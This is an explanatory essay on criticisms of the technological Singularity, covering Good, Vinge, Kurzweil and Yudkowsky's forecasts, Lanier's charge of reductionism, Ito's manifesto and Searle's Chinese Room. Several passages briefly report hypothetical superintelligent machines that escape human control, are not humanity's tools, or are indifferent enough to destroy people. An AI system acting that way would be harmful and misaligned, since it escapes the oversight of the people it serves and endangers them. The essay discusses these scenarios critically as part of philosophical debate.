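# Criticisms of the Singularity: Scientism, Reductionism and Group Certainty, and How Its Proponents Reply

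## What Singularitarians predicted and what the critics' words mean

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The idea goes back to conversations among mathematicians in the 1950s. Two Americans brought it to a wide public. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the name, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, predicted an exact year for it. A Singularitarian is someone who expects the Singularity fairly soon and thinks people should act to make it go well.

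Critics have objected to nearly every part of this. Some dispute the trend lines, or doubt that faster computers lead to better software. Others dislike the forecast's view of human beings or its believers' certainty, and these critics often use the words "reductionism" and "scientism" without defining them. Writers have also used "Singularity" loosely, for a remark about technology in general, a forecast about machines and a hope of never dying, so a good objection to one of these can fail to apply to the others.

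### The predictions

The earliest use of "singularity" in this sense is in Ulam's (1958) memorial essay, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, a mathematician and computer pioneer, about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The wording is Ulam's, and he does not mention machine intelligence there. In the preceding sentence, von Neumann wonders whether humanity might lose its curiosity about science entirely.

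In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

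Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted these passages and complained that Good had left out the disturbing part, which is that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge's paper, written for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research center, begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge knew that enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty years, and so gave a range of dates, writing, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

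He also described how the forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware would then stop improving before any machine "woke up", because people could not automate the design work needed for further progress.

Kurzweil's dates are 2029 and 2045. By 2029 a computer is to pass the Turing test, which means that a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person; Kurzweil treats this as human-level intelligence. The Singularity follows in 2045. The reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) shows how Kurzweil's 2005 book arrives at the second date, mostly from the price of hardware:

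1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computation. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
3. All living human brains together also run at about 10²⁶.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶. A year's new hardware will then come to 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

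Kurzweil calls the fourth step the Singularity, but not the second. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why hardware equal to all of humanity would not transform the world in the early 2030s if a billion times as much would do so a decade later. Kurzweil did not think hardware was enough, and he expected the study of the brain to provide the software in time.

Kurzweil has kept to both dates, 2029 and 2045. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*, he calls 2029 "the consistent date I've predicted". The 2024 sequel to his book keeps both dates, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, and he repeated them in RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026). His account of what will happen by 2045 has been less consistent. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he spoke of a billionfold increase in the intelligence of the combined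 human and machine civilization, while the two more recent reports say a millionfold. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but none was built. The period Vinge gave has not yet ended, though Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the Singularity was already under way.

### Who called themselves Singularitarians

Mark Plus, one of the Extropians (a circle that hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology), coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for people who believed in the concept of the Singularity. By the end of the decade the word had taken on a more practical meaning. *LIST*, the announcement of a Singularitarian mailing list that opened in March 1999, describes the members as people who want to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". The list was for advice on specific efforts, and its rules excluded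 futuristic debate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, made the change explicit. By his own account, reproduced on the Alignment Forum, he asked Mark Plus for ownership of the word and got it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) then defined a Singularitarian as someone who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity; thinking it probable was no longer enough. He graded the commitment at 25% for helping when an opportunity turns up, 50% for looking for opportunities and 80% for planning and creating them. The Singularity had to be a natural event that people would bring about through technology, without mystical means. It also had to be for everyone, so a person who hoped to be the first "upload", a mind copied into a computer, and to leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify.

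The concern with making the Singularity go well came a little later than the concern with speed. Yudkowsky recalled once being sure that a superintelligence would be ethical in a way that people would recognize as kindness. A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. By the 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he treated this kindness as an open question. He allowed for a possible future in which superintelligences have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and break people up for their atoms.

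In a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian," Kurzweil (2005) asked much less of a Singularitarian, who needed only to understand the Singularity and to have reflected on what it meant for his or her own life. Yudkowsky eventually tired of the vocabulary, and on a later page he complains that "Singularity" has picked up unsavory connotations and tells readers to forget the word. Others still like the label. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a writer with "singularitarian" on a business card applies it to a set of views about artificial general intelligence. A critic who attacks "the Singularitarians" may therefore be attacking activists, readers of Kurzweil, or people who merely find the forecast plausible.

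### Three common elements and a split

Despite this loose usage, Amnon Eden, who co-edited a 2013 volume in which proponents and critics answered one another, concluded that the forecasts have a common subject. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found three elements in every careful account of a Singularity by the middle of this century. The first is superintelligence, which Eden takes to be so far beyond human minds that IQ scores become meaningless. The second is acceleration, though authors disagree about what accelerates. For Good it is intelligence, for Kurzweil it is the computation that a dollar buys, and for others it is economic output. The third is discontinuity, a turning point in history beyond which nobody can see, whether it takes a few hours or several decades.

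The image behind the discontinuity is the black hole. No light escapes from inside its event horizon, so an outside observer cannot know what happens there. The mathematical meaning of "singularity" fits less well. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/(1 − t) does at t = 1, where its value goes to infinity. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, pointed out that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, as in 2ᵗ, which has a finite value and a finite slope at every date. An exponential curve has no special point, so anyone who wants one must choose it, as Kurzweil did with the factor of a billion.

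Eden's three elements describe Vinge's and Kurzweil's views well but von Neumann's poorly. Vinge had already observed that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity.

The accounts differ on who becomes superintelligent. In one scenario it is machines, and these accounts are often dark because the machines could threaten human existence if no precautions are taken. In the other it is people, who merge with their technology and overcome disease and ageing. Eden holds that newspapers and would-be debunkers have caused endless confusion by mixing up the two. Some proponents consider both scenarios. Vinge listed four routes to superintelligence (computers that wake up, networks that wake up, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain) and thought that amplifying human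 intelligence was probably easier than building an artificial one.

### Four claims in one forecast

Eden's elements describe the event. For judging criticisms it is more useful to separate what a believer asserts, and there are four assertions.

The capability claim is that machines will match and then exceed people at intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky writes, on the page where he gives up the word "Singularity", that "we can expect technology to break the upper bound on intelligence". The pace claim is that this will happen soon, through accelerating progress or self-improvement. Vinge states it most plainly in his sentence about thirty years. The two mechanisms are separate. Kurzweil derives his dates from the trend in computing, while Yudkowsky says that the Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

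The mind claim is that a mind is a pattern of information, so machines can be conscious and people can be copied into them. Kurzweil told RIA Novosti that a personality would survive even the destruction of the biological brain, because a digital brain could go on copying itself almost indefinitely. The transformation claim is that the result will remake human life, which Singularitarians present as a threat or as a promise. Vinge wrote, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended". Yudkowsky, in a more hopeful passage of the *Principles*, wrote of "the prospect of endless growth for every human being".

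An argument against one of these claims may not affect the others. Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks runaway self-improvement is improbable and gives half a dozen reasons, yet in the same paper he predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. Counted from 2016, that is 2046 at the earliest, a year after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. Walsh accepts the capability claim and rejects one mechanism of the pace claim. Kurzweil remembers a similar response to his date of 2029, which he first gave in 1999. He says Stanford held a conference on it, where the thousand people attending thought it would happen but would take a hundred years. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both superintelligence and acceleration. Chaisson denies only that the step would be special, since on a cosmic scale it is one of many rises in complexity.

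The claims are not fully independent, however. The pace claim is about how soon the capability claim comes true, so it fails if the capability claim does. The transformation claim includes both a promise and a threat. The promise of survival as a digital copy depends on the mind claim, because nobody survives if the copy is not the person. The threat does not depend on the mind claim, because a machine with no inner life could still be more capable than its makers and indifferent to them. According to Eden, serious authors have this indifference in mind as the danger, rather than the malevolent robots of films. Vinge's fears would therefore remain largely intact if a critic showed that computers cannot be conscious, although Kurzweil's hopes would be badly damaged.

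### Reductionism and scientism

Reductionism is first of all a method of understanding a thing by studying its parts. Nobody objects when a cook whose bread will not rise checks the yeast, then the oven, then the flour. Reductionism is also the view that a whole is nothing over and above its parts. Most people hold this view of a puddle, which they take to be water molecules and nothing else. As a criticism, the word means that someone has explained a thing wholly by its parts, or by one kind of description, and has left out something essential. Describing a family dinner as an intake of calories is reductionist in this sense, even if the calorie count is correct.

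Kurzweil's figure of 10²⁶ computations per second for all human brains comes from a method that measures one thing about brains and leaves out the rest, which may be harmless when comparing hardware. The claim that a digital copy continues the person depends on a view about what exists, namely that the pattern is the person and nothing essential remains in the tissue. Success with the method does not show that this view is true. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier calls the broadest form of the view cybernetic totalism, the belief that information processing is the best and complete description of reality, including people. Kurzweil anticipated objections of this kind, and the chapter of replies to critics in his 2005 book has a section on "the criticism from holism". Holism is the position that some wholes have properties that their parts do not explain.

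Scientism also has more than one meaning. It can mean trusting science too much as a source of knowledge, even believing that there is no other source. For example, a man might refuse to believe that his sister is unhappy until a questionnaire confirms it. The word can also mean using the authority of science to support a claim that science has not established, as when an actor in a white coat recommends a toothpaste. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who popularized the term in the 1940s, used it in a sense close to the second when he wrote of the "slavish imitation of the method and language of Science".

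These accusations call for different replies. Someone accused of trusting science too far can reply that the question is a scientific one after all, but someone accused of borrowing its authority has to produce the evidence or admit to guessing. The first accusation best fits the claim about minds, because it is hard to say what experiment would settle whether a copy of a person is that person. The second best fits the claim about pace. Kurzweil calculated the year 2045, and a critic who calls that date scientism is saying that the calculation does not support it and that Kurzweil has not done enough science.

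## The charge of reductionism: treating people and the world as information

Jaron Lanier, who became known in the 1980s for his work on virtual reality, attacked the Singularity from inside the computer industry. He wrote *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) for Edge, a website where well-known scientists and technologists discuss one another's ideas. It sets out the beliefs that make up cybernetic totalism, which he thought many of his colleagues shared. The missing half would have praised the computer culture he happily worked in.

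### Lanier's six beliefs

Lanier gave a partial list of what a cybernetic totalist believes:

1. Patterns of information offer the best and deepest understanding of reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience, such as the feeling of being in pain, does not exist, or is a side effect that hardly matters.
4. Darwin's theory, or something like it, is also the best description of all creativity and culture.
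5. Moore's law will make information systems better in quality as well as faster and larger.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020. To be human after that will be impossible or very different from anything we know.

"Cybernetic" comes from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. Wiener saw the same loop in a helmsman correcting a ship's course. Lanier considered this metaphor one of the most powerful anyone had found, and objected only to people who would allow no other. He thought recognizing its power and allowing no other were as far apart as "humble science and dogmatic religion".

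One of his examples is the meme, a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind as a virus spreads between bodies. The model may help explain why a tune catches on. But a person who uses no other model sees the tune as just another arrangement of bits, and so has no reason to ask what it meant to the family that sang it at a funeral.

Lanier thought his friends were confusing a workable view with the only correct one. The biologist Richard Dawkins described a person as a gene's way of making more genes, and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan described a person as a sexual organ that machines use to make more machines. The anthropologist Steve Barnett added that one could just as reasonably call a person excrement's way of making more excrement. All three descriptions work, so a description can work without being the only correct one. This is a good argument against exclusive claims, but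 it does not show that any of the descriptions is false, and a brain could still be a kind of computer, among other things.

A more technical argument concerns what counts as a computer. Lanier doubted that Martians could tell a Macintosh from a space heater. Both take in electricity and give off heat, and only someone who knows what people do with a Macintosh would recognize that it computes. If computation depends on someone to interpret it, it is an odd candidate for the most basic level of reality. Lanier conceded that disputes of this kind are largely matters of taste and faith.

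Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who was otherwise a severe critic of Lanier, also worried about the metaphor. In a conversation on Edge, he recalled that when he was a child the brain was described as a telephone switching network, then later as a digital computer, and then as a massively parallel one. He was sure that some children's book was already comparing it to the World Wide Web. These changes are a reason to doubt that the current metaphor will be the last. However, the metaphors may also have improved, since a parallel computer may well be a better model of a brain than a telephone exchange.

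Harvey Blume complained in The American Prospect (2001) that Lanier's respondents argued about practical matters and ignored his main point, which was his objection to a single all-embracing theory. Lanier was partly to blame, because he spent much of the essay on the poor state of software.

### Does the cataclysm follow?

Lanier called the sixth belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world. He said the other five beliefs "must precede" acceptance of it. He also said the forecasts of Kurzweil and other futurists follow "directly and, it would seem, inevitably" from the picture of the world that Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had drawn, so anyone who shares that picture should expect the cataclysm.

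Kurzweil is a counterexample to the first claim. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), he expected nonbiological intelligence to dominate biological intelligence by perhaps 2040 or 2050, but he also agreed with Lanier that subjective experience is real and important. He therefore held something close to the sixth belief while rejecting the third.

Dennett is a natural test of the second claim because he held something like the belief that people are mechanisms. The American Prospect quotes him as writing that "we are a sort of robot ourselves". Yet Du Pasquier (2002), in a mailing-list post titled *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, reports that Dennett's reply on Edge dismissed the hope of soon becoming immortal through cell repair as a foolish fantasy that underestimates the complexity of life. This shows that someone can regard people as machines and still find part of the prophecy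 ridiculous. The example is not decisive, because cell repair is a small part of the sixth belief and Dennett may never have accepted the fifth.

Lanier half expected this. He wondered if Dawkins and Dennett saw a flaw in the reasoning that let them avoid the conclusion, and he suggested that the prophets had confused ideal computers with real ones, which crash. If that is the flaw, the conclusion depends mostly on the fifth belief, that better hardware brings better software. The first four imply at most that a machine could in principle do what a person does. The prediction of when comes from the fifth, which is a forecast about engineering that people can accept or reject whatever they think a human being is.

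The fourth belief plays a smaller part in the argument, explaining where the first program clever enough to design its successors would come from. Lanier saw no evidence that people could write one, and he suspected his colleagues of hoping that software would evolve by itself. He argued that evolution is brilliant at improving a design but poor at strategy. It produced feet, fins and claws but never a wheel, so perhaps human thought does something that a Darwinian process cannot explain. Kurzweil replied that wheel-like structures do exist at the scale of proteins, that wheels are of little use without roads, and that evolution did produce a species that makes both. He added that he did not plan to start a huge evolutionary program and wait for intelligence to appear, but expected engineers to learn the brain's methods by studying it. This answers Lanier's objection as it applies to Kurzweil,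 whose plan does not depend on the still open question of whether thought is itself a Darwinian process.

In another reply on Edge, George Dyson, a historian of technology, reversed Lanier's complaint about real computers. McCarty (2000) reproduced his comment for a humanities discussion group in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*. Dyson thought that bad code was bringing the digital world to life, and he compared the code's leftovers and ambiguities to the primordial soup. The comparison is attractive, but the primordial soup is the only known case of life arising this way.

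### The circle of empathy

To discuss the third belief, Lanier asked readers to imagine that each person draws a circle of empathy around themselves. Things inside the circle deserve respect and rights, roughly as equals, while things outside it matter less. Liberals generally want a larger circle and conservatives a smaller one. Lanier considered whether computers should ever go inside and chose to leave them out.

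Lanier did not think anyone could prove him right or wrong. Attempts to prove that a computer could be sentient reminded him of attempts to prove the existence of God, and he concluded that deciding where to draw the circle always takes some faith. He did argue that experience exists. In Lanier's account of their debates, Dennett typically called experience an illusion that arises because one part of a machine has to model the rest. Lanier answered that even an illusion is something a person experiences. This is a strong reply to anyone who denies experience altogether, but it does not help us decide which other things have experiences.

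Lanier also distrusted people's ability to judge, and suggested that anyone who expects the arrival of a superior machine mind to be obvious should visit a dog show. *Flesh and Machines* (Brooks, 2002) gives two examples that support him, although Brooks was making a different point. Sherry Turkle, a professor and something of a critic of artificial intelligence, visited Brooks's laboratory and found herself competing with another visitor for the attention of a robot called Cog. Jim Lynch, who designed the electronics of a robotic baby doll, once hurried around the office looking for its bottle because it was crying, although he could have switched it off. If a skeptic and a designer react like this, the reactions of ordinary users are poor evidence about what is going on inside a machine.

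Brooks also noted that almost nobody objects to swatting a fly, some people object to killing a mouse, and the death of a chimpanzee is a serious matter. The degree of care corresponds fairly well to how closely the animal resembles humans in its emotions and body. On this account the circle has a blurred edge, and its placement depends less on faith than Lanier supposed. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, wanted to believe that moral progress was real, and described it as a widening of the circle through women's suffrage, civil rights, gay rights and animal rights. An advocate of machine rights could cite the same history. Lanier's practical reason for excluding computers is that people who believe in machine intelligence put up with bad software. That is a reason to be careful about what we believe, but it has little bearing on whether a particular machine can suffer.

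### Passing the test by lowering the judge

Lanier was similarly suspicious of the Turing test. When a judge cannot tell the computer from the person, Turing concluded that the computer had risen to the human level, but Lanier pointed out that the person might instead have sunk to the computer's. He thought this was already happening on a small scale every day. For example, Americans borrowed money they did not need because the programs that calculate credit ratings give higher ratings to people with a record of borrowing. The programs then seemed to assess people accurately, but only because people had changed their behavior to suit the programs.

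Lanier concluded from this that artificial intelligence cannot be distinguished from the acceptance of badly designed software, and that the whole field was an intellectual mistake. Brooks was willing to grant the premise about credit ratings, but objected that the conclusion does not follow, since a flawed test would not make intelligent machines impossible. Lanier had also mentioned an annual contest in which programs try to pass the test. Kurzweil, who had once sat on its prize committee, objected on factual grounds that the contest restricts the topics of conversation and so is not the test Turing described.

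Brooks is right about the logic, but the rest of Lanier's argument is still useful. A computer could pass the Turing test because it has become more intelligent or because the judge's standards have fallen, and telling these apart requires checking whether the standards have changed. This matters particularly for Kurzweil, who predicts that a computer will pass the test in 2029.

Both sides also speculated about motives, though these speculations have no bearing on whether a machine can think. Brooks read Lanier as afraid to give up humankind's special status, which Copernicus had damaged by moving the Earth from the center of the universe and Darwin by relating people to apes. Lanier had wondered whether Turing, persecuted for his homosexuality, was trying to escape sexuality and death by becoming a computer.

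### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil did not accept Lanier's label of cybernetic totalist. In a mailing list post, *Re: Lanier's losing his edge?*, Fabulich (2000) praised Lanier's description as an excellent summary of the phenomenon but predicted that the name would never catch on. An editor at the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, took offense and suggested, in a comment on the institute's *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, that Lanier assumes anyone who wants to go beyond the human condition must hate humanity.

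Kurzweil sided with Lanier on the third belief. He argued that science can measure what accompanies experience, such as brain activity and what people report, but not experience itself. No device could settle whether something is conscious unless its designer built philosophical assumptions into it. Some people conclude that consciousness is an illusion, and Kurzweil admitted that a worldview without it can be consistent, but he concluded that the question belongs to philosophy. He considered it the most important question about what exists, because a world that nobody experienced might as well not exist.

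Kurzweil also complained that Lanier had misrepresented him by writing as if the futurists expected intelligent software to appear out of nowhere. Kurzweil planned to copy the brain's methods region by region. He had given 2020 as the date by which $1,000 would buy enough computing power to emulate a brain, not as the date of the Singularity, and he expected the software to take until about 2030. He also did not regard the outcome as doom, and called technology a double-edged sword that amplifies both creation and destruction.

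These corrections are fair, but they don't address the second belief. Kurzweil challenges that belief mainly by asking whether Lanier, who keeps computers out of the circle of empathy, would "put neurons inside that circle." Computers can already emulate a neuron, or a substantial cluster of neurons, in great detail. If a cluster in a living brain is acceptable and an accurate emulation functions the same way, it is hard to see where Lanier could draw a line between that emulation and a whole artificial brain.

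The argument assumes that functional equivalence, doing the same job as another system whatever the material, preserves everything that matters about a neuron, which Lanier would dispute. It also assumes that a brain gets its moral standing from its neurons one at a time. But Lanier put people, not neurons, inside the circle, and nobody thinks a single neuron has rights. Critics of reductionism reject this kind of step from the status of the parts to the status of the whole.

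Replacing parts of the brain still poses a difficulty for Lanier. If a surgeon replaced a damaged piece of a woman's brain with a chip, and she talked, joked and worried as before, Lanier would presumably keep her in the circle. But his essay provides no way to decide how many chips it would take to remove her. Kurzweil accused Lanier of simply assuming that a computer cannot be conscious, as he thought the philosopher John Searle did. Lanier had more or less said so himself when he called his position a matter of faith.

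### Ito and the systems nobody controls

Lanier wrote mostly about people. Seventeen years later, Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, extended the charge to the rest of the world in *Resisting Reduction*, a manifesto subtitled *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*. He begins with photosynthesis. Plants turn sunlight, water and carbon dioxide into sugar and oxygen, which other organisms live on. Biologists sometimes call such molecules currencies. No single one works in every natural process, but the whole system has regulated itself for billions of years. Human society, by contrast, runs mainly on money and power. Ito compares companies that pursue growth for its own sake to cancers. He calls the Singularity a religion and regards it as the same worship of growth applied to computing.

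Ito's central concept is the complex adaptive system, which consists of many parts that respond to one another and change as they do so. If a city opens a new road to relieve a traffic jam, for example, people who used to take the train may start driving, which makes the old forecast wrong. Early cybernetics placed the scientist outside the system. In what Ito calls second-order cybernetics, the observer is part of the system, just as a driver is part of the traffic. Ito thinks that climate change, poverty and chronic disease are problems of this kind, and that earlier attempts at control often caused them. He calls for "Humility over Control" because such systems cannot be fully known.

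According to Ito, Singularitarians believe instead that the world is knowable, that computers can simulate it, and that enough computing power will tame it. This describes the more hopeful forecasts reasonably well, but it does not fit Vinge, who expected a future that nobody could foresee and machines that would not be humanity's tools. Nor would a machine need complete knowledge to be a threat. People have drained many wetlands without fully understanding them, and a powerful machine could do comparable damage to human society with an equally poor understanding of it.

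The complexity of a thing also does not show that machines cannot imitate it. Lanier wrote in his postscript that if anything is a complex, chaotic phenomenon, human beings are. Kurzweil agreed, but replied that chaos is part of how brains recognize patterns and that engineers can use it in machines too. A program can learn to recognize faces from examples even if its programmers have no theory of faces.

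Ito supports his warning with two historical cases. The psychologist B. F. Skinner discovered that rewards reinforce behavior, and educators organized teaching around the principle. Researchers now know that this reinforcement works only for a narrow range of learning, yet many schools still rely on drill. The eugenics movement grossly oversimplified the role of genes in society, proposed to improve humanity by selective breeding, and helped fuel the Nazi genocide.

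Skinner is the better analogy. Reinforcement is real, and the mistake was to apply it to all of education, much as someone might apply computation to all of life. The eugenicists were also wrong about the genetics, and their moral failure went far beyond oversimplification. Both cases are good reasons to be suspicious of anyone who wants to remake people on the basis of one theory. They are weaker evidence about whether a particular forecast is true, because Ito picked reductions that failed, while Brooks picked ones that succeeded. In Brooks's history, people resisted Copernicus and Darwin to protect their special status and were wrong each time, and the discovery that all living things share the same kind of DNA made humans look less special still. Anyone can list examples of either kind, so each new reduction has to be judged on its own evidence.

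### Extended intelligence and the answers to Ito

Ito proposes "extended intelligence" as an alternative to "artificial intelligence," a phrase that suggests a machine separate from people and competing with them. He would rather consider people and machines as one system and ask whether it is flourishing, meaning healthy, resilient and able to adapt.

Ito (2018) announced an essay competition on the theme with MIT Press. More than 260 people entered and ten essays won, according to MIT News' *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future*. One of the winners, Case's (2018) *How To Become A Centaur*, gave the most concrete example of extended intelligence, a chess tournament open to grandmasters, supercomputers and mixed teams. The mixed teams, or centaurs, beat both the people and the computers playing alone. Case attributes this to intelligence having more than one dimension, which lets a person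 and a machine each supply what the other lacks.

This shows that a human and a machine did better together than either did alone in that game at that time, but the advantage will last only if the human still adds something as the machine improves. Garfin reports in *Which Half is Horse?* that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sees the present as a "centaur phase" that will soon end. If Amodei is right, people who want extended intelligence will have to choose it for its own sake, even where the machine would do better alone.

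Other winners disagreed with Lanier or Ito about what follows from resisting reduction. Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite reject reduction as firmly as Lanier does, but they draw on Indigenous ways of knowing to argue for a circle of relationships that includes robots, whereas Lanier excludes machines. Gary Zhexi Zhang doubted that decentralized systems, which resemble Ito's ecosystems, would solve much by themselves. In a passage quoted in Velcro City's *The aesthetics of decentralisation*, he observes that many people produce the sharing economy's wealth but a few centralized corporations keep it. He thought governance was necessary because "the network is not identical to the commons".

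The essays became a book, *Against Reduction* (2021), by Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues. In its description of the book, the publisher grants that simplifying helps people interpret complicated situations, but says they need to know when and how to do it. Ito had already quoted the popular paraphrase of Einstein's advice to make everything as simple as possible but no simpler. Holzhey and Schillinger (2022) go further in the introduction to *The Case for Reduction*, observing that critics treat "reductive" as a devastating charge, while calling something "irreducible" instantly dignifies it.

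Many everyday reductions are harmless. A nurse who works out a dose of medicine from a child's weight is right to ignore the child's name, friends and fear of needles, but would be wrong to decide from the weight alone whether the child needs comforting. A critic who calls something reductionist therefore has to say what it leaves out and show that the omission affects its conclusion.

### What a theorem-proving machine needs

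Proving theorems is a convenient test of the capability claim because it is plainly intellectual work. Brooks mentions early programs that proved theorems from the opening pages of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to give mathematics a formal foundation. A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which either is an axiom, which the system takes for granted, or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can check every line mechanically.

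In principle it can find proofs mechanically too. It could generate every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one until it reached a proof of the theorem. If a proof exists, this method will eventually find it, but the search can take far too long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, strings of 100 symbols, so a useful machine has to search far more cleverly.

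The machine needs rules, a way of checking and an efficient search. This account does not include a theory of what a mathematician is, so Lanier can accept all of it, and so can a believer in immortal souls. The check works the same way whether the theorem comes from the first pages of *Principia* or is one that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century. For this task, the capability claim requires only that some feasible computation can find the proof, and it does not depend on the second belief, that people are nothing but patterns.

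A Singularitarian may want a single argument that computers could perform all intellectual tasks. One such argument is that brains perform these tasks and a computer could reproduce whatever the brain contributes to them. This rests on a premise about what people can do, and leaves open whether there is more to them than that. To reject the premise, a critic would have to name some ingredient of thought that affects the answers people give and that no computer could imitate. Lanier suggested that the brain might do something in rational thought that nobody has yet put into words, but that would not show that a machine could never do it.

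Theorem proving is an unusually favorable case, however, because its standard of success, unlike that of teaching, does not depend on the audience. Suppose a school replaces a teacher with software and judges the result by a quiz. If scores stay up, the software may be as good as the teacher, or the school may have reduced teaching to what the quiz measures. Here Lanier's point about the Turing test does affect the capability claim, because supporting that claim requires comparing the software with the teacher by a standard that the school did not lower to suit the software.

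Accepting that machines are very capable can also lead to an anti-reductionist conclusion. Big Medium's *AI and democracy*, a comment on an essay by Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, suggests that if machines excel at things long thought to be uniquely human, people may have been misunderstanding humanity all along. Someone who valued mathematicians only for their theorems would feel threatened by a machine that proves theorems, but others could conclude that theorems were never what made mathematicians matter.

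The charge of reductionism applies to the claim about pace only to a limited extent. Kurzweil compares computers with brains by counting computations per second, so his date will be wrong if the software is missing. But this is the ordinary objection that a forecast leaves out something relevant, and it would apply equally to a harvest forecast that ignored rain.

The mind claim, by contrast, is nearly the same as Lanier's second belief. Kurzweil's concession makes the claim harder to defend. If no instrument can detect subjective experience without philosophical assumptions, then none can show without them that a digital copy of a person has it. The copy would say that it was conscious and that the procedure had worked, but so would a machine that imitated the person perfectly and felt nothing. Someone who gave up a living brain for a digital one would be relying on a philosophical theory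 that no later experiment could confirm.

This problem applies to the transformation claim's promise that people will survive as copies, but not to its prediction of a threat. Ito's argument also casts doubt on the promise that superintelligence will solve the world's problems, since more computing power may not let anyone predict how a society will respond to the solution.

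## Whether a machine that behaves intelligently understands anything

Lanier admitted that he drew the line between people and computers on faith. John Searle, the philosopher to whom Kurzweil compared Lanier, had an argument for drawing it in much the same place. In April 1999, The New York Review of Books published *I Married a Computer*, Searle's review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. By "spiritual" Kurzweil meant conscious. He predicted in the book that within a few decades people would copy their minds onto better hardware and keep backups in case of accidents.

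Searle accepted, for the sake of argument, that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted. He replied that this had no bearing on whether they would be conscious.

### The Chinese Room

Searle first published his argument in 1980. By then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers were claiming that computers understood a certain amount of ordinary language. Searle proposed to test such claims by imagining what it would be like to do what the computer does.

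The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives the original version. An English speaker who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with two batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in the other. The person can tell the symbols apart only by shape. A third batch arrives with more rules, which specify the shapes to hand back. The person doesn't know that the third batch contains questions, that the shapes handed back are answers, or that the rules are a computer program. The program is so good that its answers could pass for a native speaker's.

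The argument then runs as follows:

1. The person in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. The person does not understand Chinese, and could not come to understand it by following the rules.
3. Running the program is therefore not enough to produce an understanding of Chinese.
4. So no other computer understands Chinese solely because it runs the program.

Searle explains the second step by the difference between syntax and semantics. Syntax is the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. Someone could spend years handing back a cross whenever a circle and a square came in without ever learning that the circle meant "rice".

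In the review, Searle adapted the story to chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, examined 200 million positions per second. It scored the final positions by about 8,000 factors and chose the move that led to the highest score. In his version, a man who had never heard of chess could follow the same steps from a rule book and win games without knowing that he was playing chess. The computer would have processed its symbols in the same way if they had stood for dance steps.

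The word "solely" limits the conclusion to programs. Searle regards the brain as a biological machine, so he believes at least one kind of machine understands things. His argument leaves open whether an artificial machine could understand something because of properties other than its program.

### Simulating a process and duplicating it

Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing the simulation of a process with its duplication. A simulation is a symbolic model of the process, whereas a duplicate can produce the same effect. Even a perfect computer simulation of the stomach, for example, would not digest a pizza. Searle argued that brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes, and that a computer modeling those processes would likewise not be conscious.

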